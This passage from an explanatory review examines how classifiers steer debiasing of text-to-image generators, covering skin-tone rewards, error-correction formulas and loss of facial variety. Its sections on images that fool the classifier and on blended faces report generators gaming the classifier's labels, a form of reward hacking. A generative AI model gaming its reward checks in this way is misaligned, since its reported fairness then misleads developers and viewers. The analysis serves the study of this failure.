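The second and third rows get the same reward, although one set contains only the two lightest tones and the other includes both ends of the scale. The formula ignores the order of the tones, so it loses one advantage of tone over race. A reward could account for the order by comparing cumulative shares, such as the share of people in the two lightest tones.

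All 16 images in a set receive the same reward, so training makes them all more likely or all less likely. It therefore reinforces a light-skinned dentist in a varied set along with the darker-skinned ones, and discourages a dark-skinned dentist in a nearly uniform set along with the rest. This signal is noisier than the distributional alignment loss, which gives each face its own target, and the noise takes many images to average out. Chance adds more noise, since even a generator that drew all four tones equally often would produce exactly four of each in only 1.5% of its sets.

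Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained model on portrait prompts for 100 occupations. The average distance from equal shares, which is the reward without its minus sign, fell from 0.556 to 0.453. This is equivalent to a dominant tone's share falling from 73% to 64%, if the other three tones are equally common. On 200 prompts describing people with random objects, the distance fell from 0.576 to 0.498.

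The improvement is modest by this measure. On the same assumption, Shen and colleagues' race training reduced the largest group's share from 88% to 43%, though they used a different generator and trained on occupation prompts like those in their test. Zhang and colleagues mention only one skin-tone classifier, so the same classifier probably provided both the rewards and the scores.

They also trained models for two other goals: scoring well on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, and drawing all the objects named in a prompt. The table shows average results over several test sets.

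| Trained for | Distance from equal tones | Preference score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.567 | 0.273 | 0.098 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.479 | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Human preference | 0.659 | 0.783 | 0.114 |
| Named objects | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.226 |
| All three | 0.499 | 0.701 | 0.182 |

Training for preference alone made skin tones less varied than in the original model. If one tone was dominant, its share rose from 74% to 82%. Developers often use preference training to make pictures more attractive, so they could undo some earlier debiasing without noticing. Training for skin tone alone lowered the preference score. Training for all three goals kept most of the gain in skin-tone variety without lowering the preference score.

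Human raters also compared two sets of six images for the same prompt, one from each model, and chose the set with more diverse skin tones. They were told to look for a balance of light and dark skin. Zhang and colleagues present the result in a chart, without percentages or discussion in the text. The paper's headline result, that people preferred the new images 80.3% of the time, is about overall image quality, not skin tone. The skin-tone comparison can show that viewers notice a difference in variety, but not that the four tones appear about equally often.

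### Tone and race as targets

With an ordered skin-tone scale, most classification errors are small. SkinToneNet's predictions were usually within one step of the label, and a doctor at step 5 looks much the same to a viewer as one at step 6. Race categories have no such order, so the error of classifying an Indian face as Latino can't be measured in steps. However, small errors on a skin-tone scale still matter if each step has its own target share.

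In existing generators, racial balance and skin-tone balance can diverge. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) made 15,000 images with each of three generators from prompts that named a job, a place or a surname. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the racial shares in American census data but had the widest range of skin tones. The people whom a classifier labelled Black had much darker skin in its images, with an average lightness (L*) of 31.5, than in those of Flux Schnell (48.0) or Imagen 4 Fast (50.1).

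Matias and colleagues found a similar mismatch in photographs. They ran SkinToneNet on widely used face datasets, and none had a substantial share of people in steps 6 to 10, not even FairFace, whose creators set out to balance race. A generator that matched FairFace's mix of races could therefore still draw few people with dark skin.

Conversely, a balanced range of skin tones can leave out a racial group. A generator could draw White people for the lighter tones and Black people for the darker ones, with no East Asian people, and receive the same tone reward as one that included them. The overlap in skin colour between East Asian and White faces in FairFace's photographs gives this some support, but it is still an inference for retrained generators because Zhang and colleagues did not report race.

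A generator might also darken a person's skin and leave the rest of the face unchanged. If the classifier responds mainly to colour, this receives as much reward as drawing a different person, and any training term that penalises changes to the original picture favours it. The result might look natural, since people with the same features can have very different skin tones, but viewers could see a set of nearly identical faces in different shades. None of the retraining experiments described here measured how often this happens.

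In all three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, skin tone was tied to facial features, and faces with darker skin resembled each other more than faces with lighter skin did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity in Imagen 4 Fast was 0.405 for images in the darkest band and 0.183 for those in the next, although the darkest band contained only 40 images. Retraining such a model to produce darker skin could therefore also make it produce a narrow set of facial features. A reward based on skin tone would not penalise this, just as it would not penalise darkening the skin without changing the features.

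Lighting is a further difficulty because the generator produces the light as well as the person. It could raise the share of faces classified as "dark" by making the pictures dimmer. Matias and colleagues have shown that lighting changes how a classifier labels photographs, but whether retraining leads a generator to dim its pictures is untested. A researcher could in principle correct a photograph's label by measuring the person's skin under a standard lamp. A generated face has no skin colour outside the picture, so the best available check is how viewers judge its skin tone after allowing for the light. The MST-E results suggest that a sufficiently varied group of annotators could provide this check.

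A developer could also set targets for tone within each racial group, much as Shen and colleagues did for age within combinations of gender and race. This would prevent a generator from representing Black people only with light skin, or light skin only with White people. But four races and four tones make 16 combinations, so a set of 16 images would contain only one example of each on average. Equal shares of each tone within a group would also make little sense, because they would require as many Black people in the lightest tone as in the darkest. The developer would have to decide what range of tones each group should have, and would again need race labels to apply that decision.

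## How classifier errors shift the proportions a model learns

Researchers who balance gender, race or skin tone rely on a classifier that puts some faces in the wrong category. These errors make the reported shares wrong in an audit, and they change the generator itself when the classifier is used in training. If the classifier misses many of the women in a set of images, training continues until the classifier's count of women reaches the target, and by then the generator produces too many women.

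### From error rates to shares

Suppose that a share p of the generated faces are women, and that the classifier recognises a share a of the women and a share b of the men. These are its per-class accuracies. It correctly labels pa of all the faces as women, and it also labels (1 − p)(1 − b) as women, which are the men it gets wrong. The share of women it reports is therefore

r = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

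If training changes p until r equals a target t, the actual share of women is

p = (t − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, derive the same relationship to measure finished generators. Applying it to a training target is an inference from their formula, and they did not test this use. The inference assumes that the error rates stay fixed during training and that training fully reaches the target.

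If the target is half women and a hypothetical classifier recognises 90% of women and 98% of men, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.02)/0.88, or 54.5% women. Of 1,000 images, 545 would show women and 455 would show men. The classifier would label 491 of the women and 9 of the men as women, for a total of 500. If it recognised only 70% of women and 95% of men, the same target would produce 69% women.

The group that the classifier recognises less well is thus overrepresented when the target is half and half. The shift depends on the difference between the two accuracies:

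p − 1/2 = (b − a) / (2(a + b − 1))

If the target is equal numbers of women and men, a classifier that correctly labels 80% of each group makes errors that cancel out, and the generator still produces equal numbers. The errors don't cancel out when the target is uneven, as in one experiment where Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% old people. If a classifier were 90% accurate for both young and old faces, it would label 25% of faces as old when only 19% were, because it would mislabel a tenth of the larger young group.

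Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. For example, assuming men were the larger group, the gender training of Shen and colleagues reached a reported share of only 38.5% women. We can calculate the actual share by using the reported share in place of the target. If the classifier's accuracy were 90% for women and 98% for men, the actual share would be 41.5%.

The error rates can also change because the generator starts drawing different people. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the gender of 75% of Black women, the average that Krishnan and colleagues found, but 95% of White women and 95% of men. If all the women in the images are White, a target of 50% women produces 50% women. If half of them are Black, the average accuracy for women drops to 85% and the same target produces 56% women. Training on race can therefore shift the gender balance even if the classifier stays the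 same. The assumption of fixed error rates would fail completely under classifier exploitation, in which a generator learns to change the classifier's output but not what viewers see.

### More than two groups

With more categories, the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. Its entry M_ij is the share of faces truly in group j that the classifier labels as group i. If p and r are now lists of actual and reported shares, then

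r = Mp

and a generator whose reported shares match the target t has the actual shares

p = M⁻¹t

Here is an invented matrix for three groups.

| Classifier's label | White faces | Latino faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| Latino | 8% | 65% | 3% |
| Black | 2% | 5% | 95% |

With a target of one third each, the generator would draw 21% White, 47% Latino and 32% Black people. White people get the smallest share, even though the classifier recognises 90% of them, because it also labels 30% of Latino faces as White. Those mislabelled faces make up 14 of the 33 percentage points labelled White. A group's share therefore depends on the classifier's errors on other groups as well as on that group.

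Some targets are impossible to reach. If the classifier recognised 25% of Latino faces, about as many as the FairFace classifier did, and rarely gave that label to anyone else, it would label at most 25% of the generated people as Latino, even if the generator drew nobody else. A target of one seventh would be possible, but if the classifier also labelled 5% of all other faces as Latino, 46% of the generated people would have to be Latino to meet it. Merging Latino faces with White and Middle Eastern ones prevents this kind of shift.

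### Measured errors on generated faces

To measure the error in reported shares, researchers need generated faces with reliable labels. Teo and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Both are GANs, an older type of generator than diffusion models, trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ. The workers also labelled about 2,000 images that Stable Diffusion had made from four neutral prompts. Teo and colleagues treated these labels as the truth, so their "true" shares are shares of perceived gender.

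Teo and colleagues then drew 30 batches of 400 images from each collection and averaged the classifiers' results. In the StyleGAN2 images, 64.2% of the people were women. ResNet-18, with an average accuracy of about 97%, classified 61% as women. The paper expresses this error of about three percentage points as 4.98% of the true share. VGG-16, with an average accuracy of 86%, classified 53.2% as women, which made the generator look close to balanced.

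Teo and colleagues used CLIP to classify gender in Stable Diffusion's images, and its relative errors ranged from 1.49% to 9.14%. The largest was for the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", where CLIP reported 20.3% women and the true share was 18.6%. CLIP misclassified only 2.5% of men, but men made up most of the images, so its estimate of the share of women was 1.7 percentage points too high. Changing "one person" to "a person" in the prompt had a far larger effect, raising the true share of women from 22.6% to 54.8%.

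The table shows each classifier's accuracies and measurement errors. The figures in the last column come from applying the training formula to these accuracies, not from an experiment.

| Classifier | Women recognised | Men recognised | Relative error in measured share | Women drawn at a reported 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 4.98% | 51.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 5.45% | 52.0% |
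| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 7.17% | 52.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 17.13% | 58.2% |
| CLIP (on Stable Diffusion) | 99.8% | 97.5% | 1.49–9.14% | 48.8% |

Errors in the more accurate classifiers shift the proportions by one or two percentage points. This is small compared with the imbalance that remained after Shen and colleagues trained a model to balance gender, when the larger group still made up 61.5% of the images. With a classifier like VGG-16, the shift is substantial.

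Teo and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on some earlier claims of progress. A 2020 method for making GANs fairer, which used the same ResNet-18 code, had a reported relative improvement of 2.35% for gender. Two later methods, one by Teo and colleagues, had further reported improvements of 0.32% and 0.75%. All three figures are smaller than the 4.98% measurement error. The comparison is rough because the improvements are in a fairness score, while the error is in a share of women.

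An improvement smaller than the measurement error can still be real. If researchers use the same classifier before and after debiasing, and its error rates don't change, then

r₂ − r₁ = (a + b − 1)(p₂ − p₁)

The reported change is in the right direction and only somewhat too small, but it can be misleading when the shares are close to an equal split. With ResNet-18's accuracies, a reported share of 48% women corresponds to an actual share of 49.8%, and a reported 50% corresponds to 51.9%. A method that moved the reported share from 48% to 50% would appear to reach balance while moving the actual share away from it.

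Classifier errors are much less likely to explain a large reported improvement than a small one. Assuming men were the larger group throughout, the gender training of Shen and colleagues raised the reported share of women from 16.5% to 38.5%. Given ResNet-18's accuracies, the actual shares would be 15.9% and 39.6%.

### Correcting the measurement

Teo and colleagues call their correction method CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. They first measure a and b on labelled photographs. They then classify several batches of generated images and calculate the average reported share r̄. The corrected estimate is

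p̂ = (r̄ − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For StyleGAN2 and ResNet-18, this gives (0.610 − 0.017)/0.93, or 63.8% women, close to the true 64.2%. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, they apply the same correction to both ends of the range

r̄ ± 1.96 σ/√s

where s is the number of batches and σ is the standard deviation of their results. The uncorrected interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8% and did not include the true share. Generating more images would not have helped, because the interval would have become narrower around the wrong value. The corrected interval was 62.9% to 64.6%.

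Averaged over the four classifiers, CLEAM reduced the relative error in StyleGAN2 from 8.68% to 0.90% for gender and from 8.75% to 0.39% for black hair, the other attribute tested. The average error for Stable Diffusion fell from 5.75% to 0.44%. Teo and colleagues also simulated generators in which one category's share ranged from 50% to 90%, and the average error after correction was at most 0.75%.

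For StyleSwin and VGG-16, CLEAM still overestimated the share of women, at 66.8% when the true share was 65.6%, and its interval of 66.0% to 67.5% just missed the true value. Teo and colleagues also tested an existing correction method called BBSE, which left errors of 3.38% to 4.20%. They suggest that BBSE did worse because it assumes that generated faces in each category look like photographed ones and that only the shares of the categories differ. This explanation seems incomplete, since CLEAM also assumes that error rates measured on photographs apply to generated faces.

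CLEAM can't reliably correct for a poor classifier. It divides by a + b − 1, where a and b are the classifier's accuracies on the two categories. This divisor is 0.93 for ResNet-18. With accuracies of 25% and 95%, it would be 0.20, and an error of one percentage point in the reported share would become five points in the estimate. Teo and colleagues tested only attributes with two categories. Race has more, so correcting its proportions would require a full confusion matrix, with uncertainty in every entry.

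### From photographs to generated faces

The correction works only if a and b are right for generated faces. Teo and colleagues report that, in their tests, accuracy on photographs was a good approximation of accuracy on generated faces. Those tests were favourable to the approximation, because both GANs had been trained to imitate the portraits in CelebA-HQ and the Stable Diffusion prompts were for faces. Other researchers have found signs of domain shift, a loss of accuracy when a classifier trained on one kind of image is applied to another.

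Chuang and colleagues considered using the FairFace classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but found that domain shift "significantly impairs its performance". They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the drop was or which categories it affected. They used CLIP instead and also had people label images of the same 20 test professions. For the original model, the distance from equal shares for race was 0.528 with CLIP's labels and 0.723 with human labels. If one of the five groups was dominant and the others were equally common, these distances would correspond to a dominant group's share of 67% and 85%, respectively.

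People labelled 25 images per profession and CLIP labelled 100. The smaller sample adds only 0.01 to 0.02 of random imbalance on this measure, so most of the difference probably comes from the labels. CLIP also understated the improvement from debiasing, with a drop of 0.073 compared with 0.134 with human labels. This fits the formula for reported changes, in which errors shrink the apparent effect. It also raises doubts about whether CLIP was a good replacement for FairFace, which Chuang and colleagues did not compare with human labels.

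FairFace performed much better in a more recent audit. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used it to label 56,000 portraits from eight generators, four Western and four Chinese. They first tested it on photographs, where it was 97% accurate for gender and 90% for race. They then tested it on faces generated from prompts that named the group, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", and checked whether its labels matched the prompts. Gender classification was nearly perfect. When they added emotions to the prompts, FairFace still classified at least 97% of each gender correctly, and it confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time.

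Using the prompt as the true label may make the test too easy, because a generator prompted for an Asian woman may produce a stereotypical face that any classifier would recognise. The people it generates for "a photo of a doctor" can be harder to classify, and these are the faces that matter in debiasing. The test can also understate the classifier's accuracy, because when an image doesn't match its prompt, a correct label is counted as an error. The high accuracies suggest that this seldom happened.

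The audit also left out some difficult cases. Wei and colleagues replaced images in which the software found no face, which happened most often with prompts for fearful people because some generators drew them with their hands over their faces. They also merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one category, "Others", after FairFace had done much worse on Indian and Latino faces in photographs. In a separate test, 19 people recognised White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with each other. Faces may therefore give too little information for a better classifier to remove these errors.

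The two findings about FairFace do not necessarily contradict each other. Chuang and colleagues used an older generator and prompts that named only a profession, and they kept Indian and Latino as separate categories. Wei and colleagues asked newer generators for front-facing portraits and merged the groups that were hardest to distinguish. FairFace could easily do well in the second setting and poorly in the first.

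Human labels test a classifier more strictly than prompts do. For *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1.2 million AI-generated faces and labelled them automatically for gender, age and skin tone. They considered existing tools such as Face++ and InsightFace unsuitable, partly because these had been developed for photographs and did not work well enough on generated faces. They trained their own classifiers on top of CLIP, using photographs labelled with information from IMDb and Wikipedia. Three people then labelled samples of the images, and their majority vote was treated as the correct label.

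Lin and colleagues' automatic gender labels matched the majority vote for 91.2% and 92.3% of the images in two random samples. Among images that an earlier dataset had labeled differently, they matched it for 86.9% and 91.7%. The earlier dataset's labels were accurate for only 70.9% of the images in one of the random samples, so the choice of classifier can make a large difference to accuracy even for gender.

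The accuracy of about 92% that Lin and colleagues report is lower than Wei and colleagues' figure, but Lin and colleagues tested their own classifier, not FairFace. Their images also came from collections of deepfake videos, in which software replaces or animates a real person's face, not from text-to-image generators. The results make it plausible that gender accuracy drops on some generated faces, but they don't show how well FairFace works on Stable Diffusion's images. If a classifier were right for 88% of women and 96% of men, an average of 92%, a model trained to a target of half women would produce about 55% women.

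The skin-tone labels in AI-Face may contain much larger errors. Lin and colleagues found each face's main skin colour and chose the nearest swatch on the Monk scale. This put 66% of the collection in tones 5 and 6 and less than 1% in tones 1 to 3. Jin and colleagues had found that nearest-colour matching tends to assign most faces to the middle of the scale, so the labels probably exaggerate how common tones 5 and 6 are. The published comparison with human labels covers gender and age but not skin tone. A developer who used this method to train a generator towards equal shares of all ten tones might find it almost impossible to generate natural-looking faces that the method labels as the lightest tones.

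Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels by hand and agreed with them on 48 of 50 images. With so small a sample, the real rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. There is therefore decent evidence that classifiers can label gender on clear, conventional faces. The evidence for FairFace's race labels comes mainly from prompts that name a group and from merged categories.

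Retraining may also produce faces that are harder to classify than those in any of these tests. When Shen and colleagues debiased several kinds of prompts at once, the generator seemed more likely to blend male and female characteristics. A developer would therefore need to measure a and b on images from the retrained generator as well as the original.

### Using the same labels for training and evaluation

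Researchers usually test a debiased generator with another automatic classifier, which can't detect the shift if it has the same error rates as the one used in training. For example, if the training classifier recognises 70% of women and 95% of men, training to a target of half women produces 69% women. An evaluation classifier with the same accuracies would label exactly 50% of the images as women, giving a measured gender gap of 0 when the actual gap is 0.38. One that recognised 95% of both women and men would label 67% as women, which would reveal most of the shift.

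It is enough for both classifiers to miss the same proportion of women and the same proportion of men, even if they misclassify different faces. Training a second network on the same dataset removes errors specific to the first network, but not those that both learned from the labels. If annotators tended to label light-skinned Latino people as White, for example, both networks would probably do so too. They would also look accurate on other photographs from that dataset, because the same annotators labelled those photographs.

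The extreme case is using a single classifier for both training and evaluation, as Zhang and colleagues probably did for skin tone. Shen and colleagues were more careful and used separate classifiers for evaluation, but they don't name the dataset those classifiers were trained on when they describe the evaluation. For race, it was probably FairFace, which they also used for training, judging by their need for the same four merged groups.

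The missing detail also affects how to interpret the joint model's smaller gender gap, because gender-only training used a classifier trained on CelebA, while joint training used one trained on FairFace. If the gender classifier used for evaluation was also trained on FairFace, part of the joint model's advantage could come from the shared labels. If it was trained on CelebA, the shared labels would have favored the gender-only model instead.

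Choosing which version of a model to report can add to the problem. Shen and colleagues saved the generator every 200 training steps and reported the best version, chosen from 50 candidates in the gender experiment. They had ten validation occupations, separate from the test occupations, which reduces the risk of choosing a version that did well on the test by chance. But if they judged the versions with a classifier, they would still tend to choose those that fitted its errors.

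Having people label a modest number of images would be a better check. With 400 randomly chosen images, the margin of error for a share near one half is about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 69% women from 50%, but not 52% from 50%. These labelers should not be the annotators whose labels trained the classifier, because they could repeat the same errors.

### Correcting the training target

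Instead of correcting the measurement afterwards, a developer could in principle change the target before training. To obtain an actual share t, the developer would train until the classifier reported

t′ = ta + (1 − t)(1 − b)

For the classifier that recognises 70% of women and 95% of men, the corrected target is 37.5% women, which is the share it reports when half of the people are actually women. For several groups, the corrected target is t′ = Mt. With the invented confusion matrix above, the developer would aim for 41% White, 25% Latino and 34% Black people to get one third of each.

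The distributional alignment loss of Shen and colleagues doesn't correct for classifier errors. They draw the categories for each batch from the desired distribution and use the classifier's predictions as they are. Their confidence threshold measures how stable an image's target is across random draws, not how likely the classifier is to be right, so it doesn't compensate for these errors. The skin-tone reward of Zhang and colleagues also uses the classifier's counts without correction. Other debiasing methods may correct their targets.

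The correction would be easy to add to the alignment loss, since the program could draw categories from t′ instead of t. It would fix the count but not the labels of individual faces. In the example with a corrected target of 37.5%, women misclassified as men would make up 15% of all images. Many of them would get a male target, and the loss would push their faces further towards what the classifier labels male. Changing their faces would also change the error rates on which the correction was based.

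If the target is half men and half women, a developer could also adjust the probability at which the classifier switches from "man" to "woman" until it recognised both groups equally well. The errors would then cancel out in the count. The classifier's probabilities would need a matching adjustment for the alignment loss, which uses them and not just the final label.

Both approaches need accurate error rates for the images the generator currently produces. To measure an accuracy of around 70% to within three percentage points, a developer would need human labels for about 900 generated images of women, plus a separate sample of images of men. Labelling that many images at every training step would be impractical, but the developer could do it at a few points during training and adjust the target each time.

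## How the classifier's idea of a group shapes the faces the model draws

The attribute classifier influences what the faces look like as well as how many there are of each group. A generator can draw the right number of women and still draw the same kind of woman every time. The distributional alignment loss pushes androgynous and racially mixed faces to look more typical of one category, and does the same to faces already in the right category.

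### The reward for certainty

Suppose the generator draws a woman, the target for that image is female, and the classifier gives that category a probability of 0.70. The image already counts as female, so changing the face can't improve the balance. But its cross-entropy is 0.36, and it would fall to 0.05 at a probability of 0.95. Training therefore favours any change that raises the probability. With a classifier trained on celebrity portraits, that could mean longer hair or more make-up.

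The pressure matters more as training goes on. At first, most of the loss comes from images of men that were assigned female targets. Once the generator draws about as many women as men, most faces already match their targets, and much of the remaining loss comes from faces that the classifier labels with low confidence.

A classifier learns a boundary between two categories, and its confidence usually grows with distance from that boundary. The face it most confidently labels "female" may therefore exaggerate whatever distinguishes the women in the training photographs from the men, rather than look like an average woman's face.

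In Shen and colleagues' method, the penalty for departing from the original image counteracts this pressure unevenly. In the gender experiment, the penalty has a weight of 8 if the original model had already drawn a woman. Raising the classifier's probability that she is a woman from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.31, and a change of only 0.04 in the combined CLIP and DINO distance would cancel that gain. If the original model had drawn a man, the weight for the face is 0.32, and the face could change by almost 1 before the penalty outweighed the gain. For comparison, retraining the text encoder changed whole images by an average of 0.53 on the same kind of measure. The classifier's idea of a woman therefore has the most influence on the women whom retraining adds. This is an inference from the weights, and Shen and colleagues did not test it by comparing the added women with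 the original ones.

### Images that fool the classifier

Shen and colleagues retrained different parts of Stable Diffusion to balance gender. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that a generator's images can meet a classifier's criteria without satisfying viewers. The model's main network, which predicts noise, is a U-Net. The similarity columns compare each new image with the one the original model made from the same noise, and 1 means identical.

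| Retrained part | Gender gap | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompt tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Judging by these numbers, a developer would retrain the U-Net, alone or with the text encoder. Either option reduces the gap at least as much as the others, and retraining the U-Net alone changes the pictures least. All four versions fit their prompts about equally well.

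However, some faces from the retrained U-Net had damaged skin texture, and in others the classifier predicted one gender while the lead author saw another. The generator could meet its training target with faces that the classifier mislabeled.

This can happen because the classifier's gradient doesn't require the pixel changes to form a feature that a person would associate with women. A faint pattern in the skin is enough if the classifier responds to it. The U-Net can learn to add such a pattern because it controls fine detail at every step, which may also be why the skin looked worse.

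Retraining only the text encoder leaves the model less room to fool the classifier, because it changes only the numbers that describe the prompt, and an unchanged U-Net still turns them into a picture. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend retraining the text encoder or the prompt tokens, so that the model changes a person's whole appearance instead of manipulating "low-level pixels". The gender gap is larger when only the text encoder is retrained (0.23) than when both networks are (0.17), but some of that difference may come from images that fool the classifier.

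The gender gap can't reveal the problem because it counts only the classifier's labels. If the classifier labels 50 of 100 firefighters as women, but 15 of those look like men to viewers who agree with the other labels, the reported gap is 0 while the gap viewers see is 0.30. The similarity scores don't reveal it either, because a high score can mean that the generator changed only what was necessary to draw a woman, or that it changed almost nothing and the classifier's label changed anyway.

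The paper shows examples of these images but gives no rate, so it is unclear how common they were. Only the lead author judged them. It is also unclear from the captions whether the labels came from the training classifier or the evaluation classifier. If they came from the evaluation classifier, the generator had learned changes that fooled a network it was never trained against, and the gap of 0.17 would be harder to trust.

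### Faces that blend male and female features

Shen and colleagues saw a different side effect when they retrained the generator on four kinds of prompt at once, balancing gender and race together. The prompts included sports prompts of the form "a person playing yoga" and descriptions such as "hot personal trainer".

| Kind of prompt | Prompts in training | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Race gap before | Race gap after |
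|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Sports | 250 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Occupations with a style or setting | 150 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Descriptions of people | 40 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

All the gaps shrank, but the generator appeared more likely to blend male and female characteristics than after training on occupations alone. Shen and colleagues mention the blending in one sentence and do not count the faces that show it.

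Blended faces seem to contradict the pressure towards certainty, since a face with features of both genders should leave a classifier unsure. The training may have been incomplete. The gender gap for occupations was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when the joint training covered only occupations, so the broader task was evidently harder.

The classifier may also have classified these faces with high confidence. If it relies heavily on make-up, the generator can lower the loss by adding make-up to a face that otherwise still looks male, and the penalty for changing the original picture favours such a small edit. The classifier's probabilities could help distinguish the two explanations, but Shen and colleagues don't report them for these faces. Values near 0.6 would suggest an unfinished change, and values near 0.99 that a few cues had been enough.

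Many people have blended faces, so such a face is not a defect in itself. But the generator may draw them because they are an easy way to get the classifier to assign a particular label. The number of women counted in the score would then again differ from the number that viewers see.

### What the safeguards can prevent

The face-realism loss discourages smeared or distorted features, but it does not depend on the gender or race of the closest real face. A generated man who resembles a male celebrity gets a low penalty even if the classifier labels him as a woman. The loss also compares each generated face separately with the photographs, so a hundred faces could all come to resemble the same photograph without extra penalty. Shen and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 1 in the gender experiment and 0.1 in the race experiment.

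The image-similarity loss does more to protect variety, because the original pictures differ in pose, background and composition. But it can also make the model more likely to exploit the classifier. The loss penalizes smaller changes less, and an invisible change that produces the required classification alters the picture less than a visible one.

The confidence threshold can leave faces in the middle of the ranking alone, but it can't prevent the generator from exaggerating the features of the other faces or from altering those faces so that the classifier mislabels them.

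A separate evaluation classifier can expose changes that work only on the classifier used in training, but it can't expose the generator's use of a cue that both classifiers rely on, such as lipstick. People can catch both kinds of error by looking at the pictures, which is how Shen and colleagues found the mismatches.

They took two further precautions against overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training setup. They varied the number of denoising steps between 19 and 23 so that the generator couldn't tune its images to one fixed schedule. They also measured the final similarity scores with larger versions of CLIP and DINO than they had used in training.

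These measures did not prevent every side effect, even when Shen and colleagues left the U-Net unchanged. For each of 19 prompts written by real users, they compared six images from the original model with six from the version debiased for gender and race. The debiased model still drew squirrels, dinosaurs and most celebrities well, but one face had an unnatural texture, some cartoons became noisier, and the rapper Snoop Dogg seemed less recognisable. The lead author again made these judgements alone and cautions that they may not generalise, especially since the original model sometimes drew unnatural images too.

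An outside comparison was less favourable. It used FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photographs, so lower scores are better. In a table compiled by d'Audiffret and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 120.1 on faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, while the version retrained with Shen and colleagues' method scores 161.5. Both figures come from the developers of DiffLens, a competing method. D'Audiffret and colleagues repeated the measurement for the original model and got a similar score, 117.1, but they did not repeat it for the retrained one. FID combines image quality and variety in one number, so the higher score could mean that the retrained model's images are poorer, less varied, or both.

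### Variety within each group

A loss of variety after retraining would add to a problem that many generators already have. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured how much people of the same race resemble each other in SDXL's images. They generated 1,000 images for each of six races and used their own race classifier, trained on FairFace, to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between each face and all the others of the same race.

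White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least, with an average similarity of 0.61. In a small sample the researchers examined by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and all the women appeared to wear traditional clothes. The exact values depend on the features the race classifier registers, so another network might rank some of the groups differently, but the sample images make the result for Middle Eastern people credible.

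If a generator draws Middle Eastern people as near copies of each other, debiasing that raises their share of the images produces more near copies. The image-similarity loss also uses the original images as its reference, so it preserves any lack of variety in them.

AlDahoul and colleagues addressed the two problems with separate models. To balance the groups' shares, they retrained SDXL on its own pictures, made from prompts that named a race, a gender and a profession. To increase variety, they retrained it on Flickr photographs that their classifier had sorted by race. The second model lowered the average similarity from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino faces. They compared only this model with the original, so it is unknown whether the first model changed how alike people of the same race looked.

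Uniform faces can also affect what viewers believe. In one experiment, American participants looked at six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men and then estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Those who saw six bearded men gave higher estimates than people who had seen no pictures, and those who saw more varied faces gave lower ones. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI made no significant difference. Participants answered immediately after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

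D'Audiffret and colleagues provide more recent evidence that fairness methods can reduce variety. Their method steers each batch with text descriptions and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In one example, the original model drew six women, some looking or turning away from the camera. Steering towards equal shares of men and women changed three of them into men, but all six now faced straight ahead in the centre of the picture. When the researchers added a second term that rewards unusual images, one man turned his head again and gained a moustache, and one woman looked older.

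Six pictures can only illustrate the effect, but a larger test, with eyeglasses as the attribute, also showed a drawback to strong steering. The researchers generated 5,000 small celebrity-style portraits at each setting. The shares below follow from their fairness scores.

| Steering strength | People with eyeglasses | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16.2 |
| 200 | 27% | 11.6 |
| 600 | 39% | 21.2 |

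Moderate steering improved the FID, at least partly because the reference photographs were balanced too. Steering further towards an even split made the FID worse than it had been at the start. The term for unusual images recovered only a little variety. In a smaller test at a strength of 200, it raised a measure of the effective number of distinct images from 6.5 to 6.7.

Steering towards eyeglasses also changed the gender balance of the pictures, evidently because the system associated glasses with gender. At the highest steering strength, the larger gender's share rose from 57% to 74%, although the descriptions mentioned only eyeglasses.

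These results do not carry over directly to retraining. D'Audiffret and colleagues push each image as it is generated, with a strength the user sets, whereas retraining changes the model once and balances the push against other training losses. Both approaches reward images for being clear examples of a category, so a similar drop in variety is plausible after retraining. Shen and colleagues did not report how similar the faces within each group were before and after their training.

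### Reward models that favour some groups

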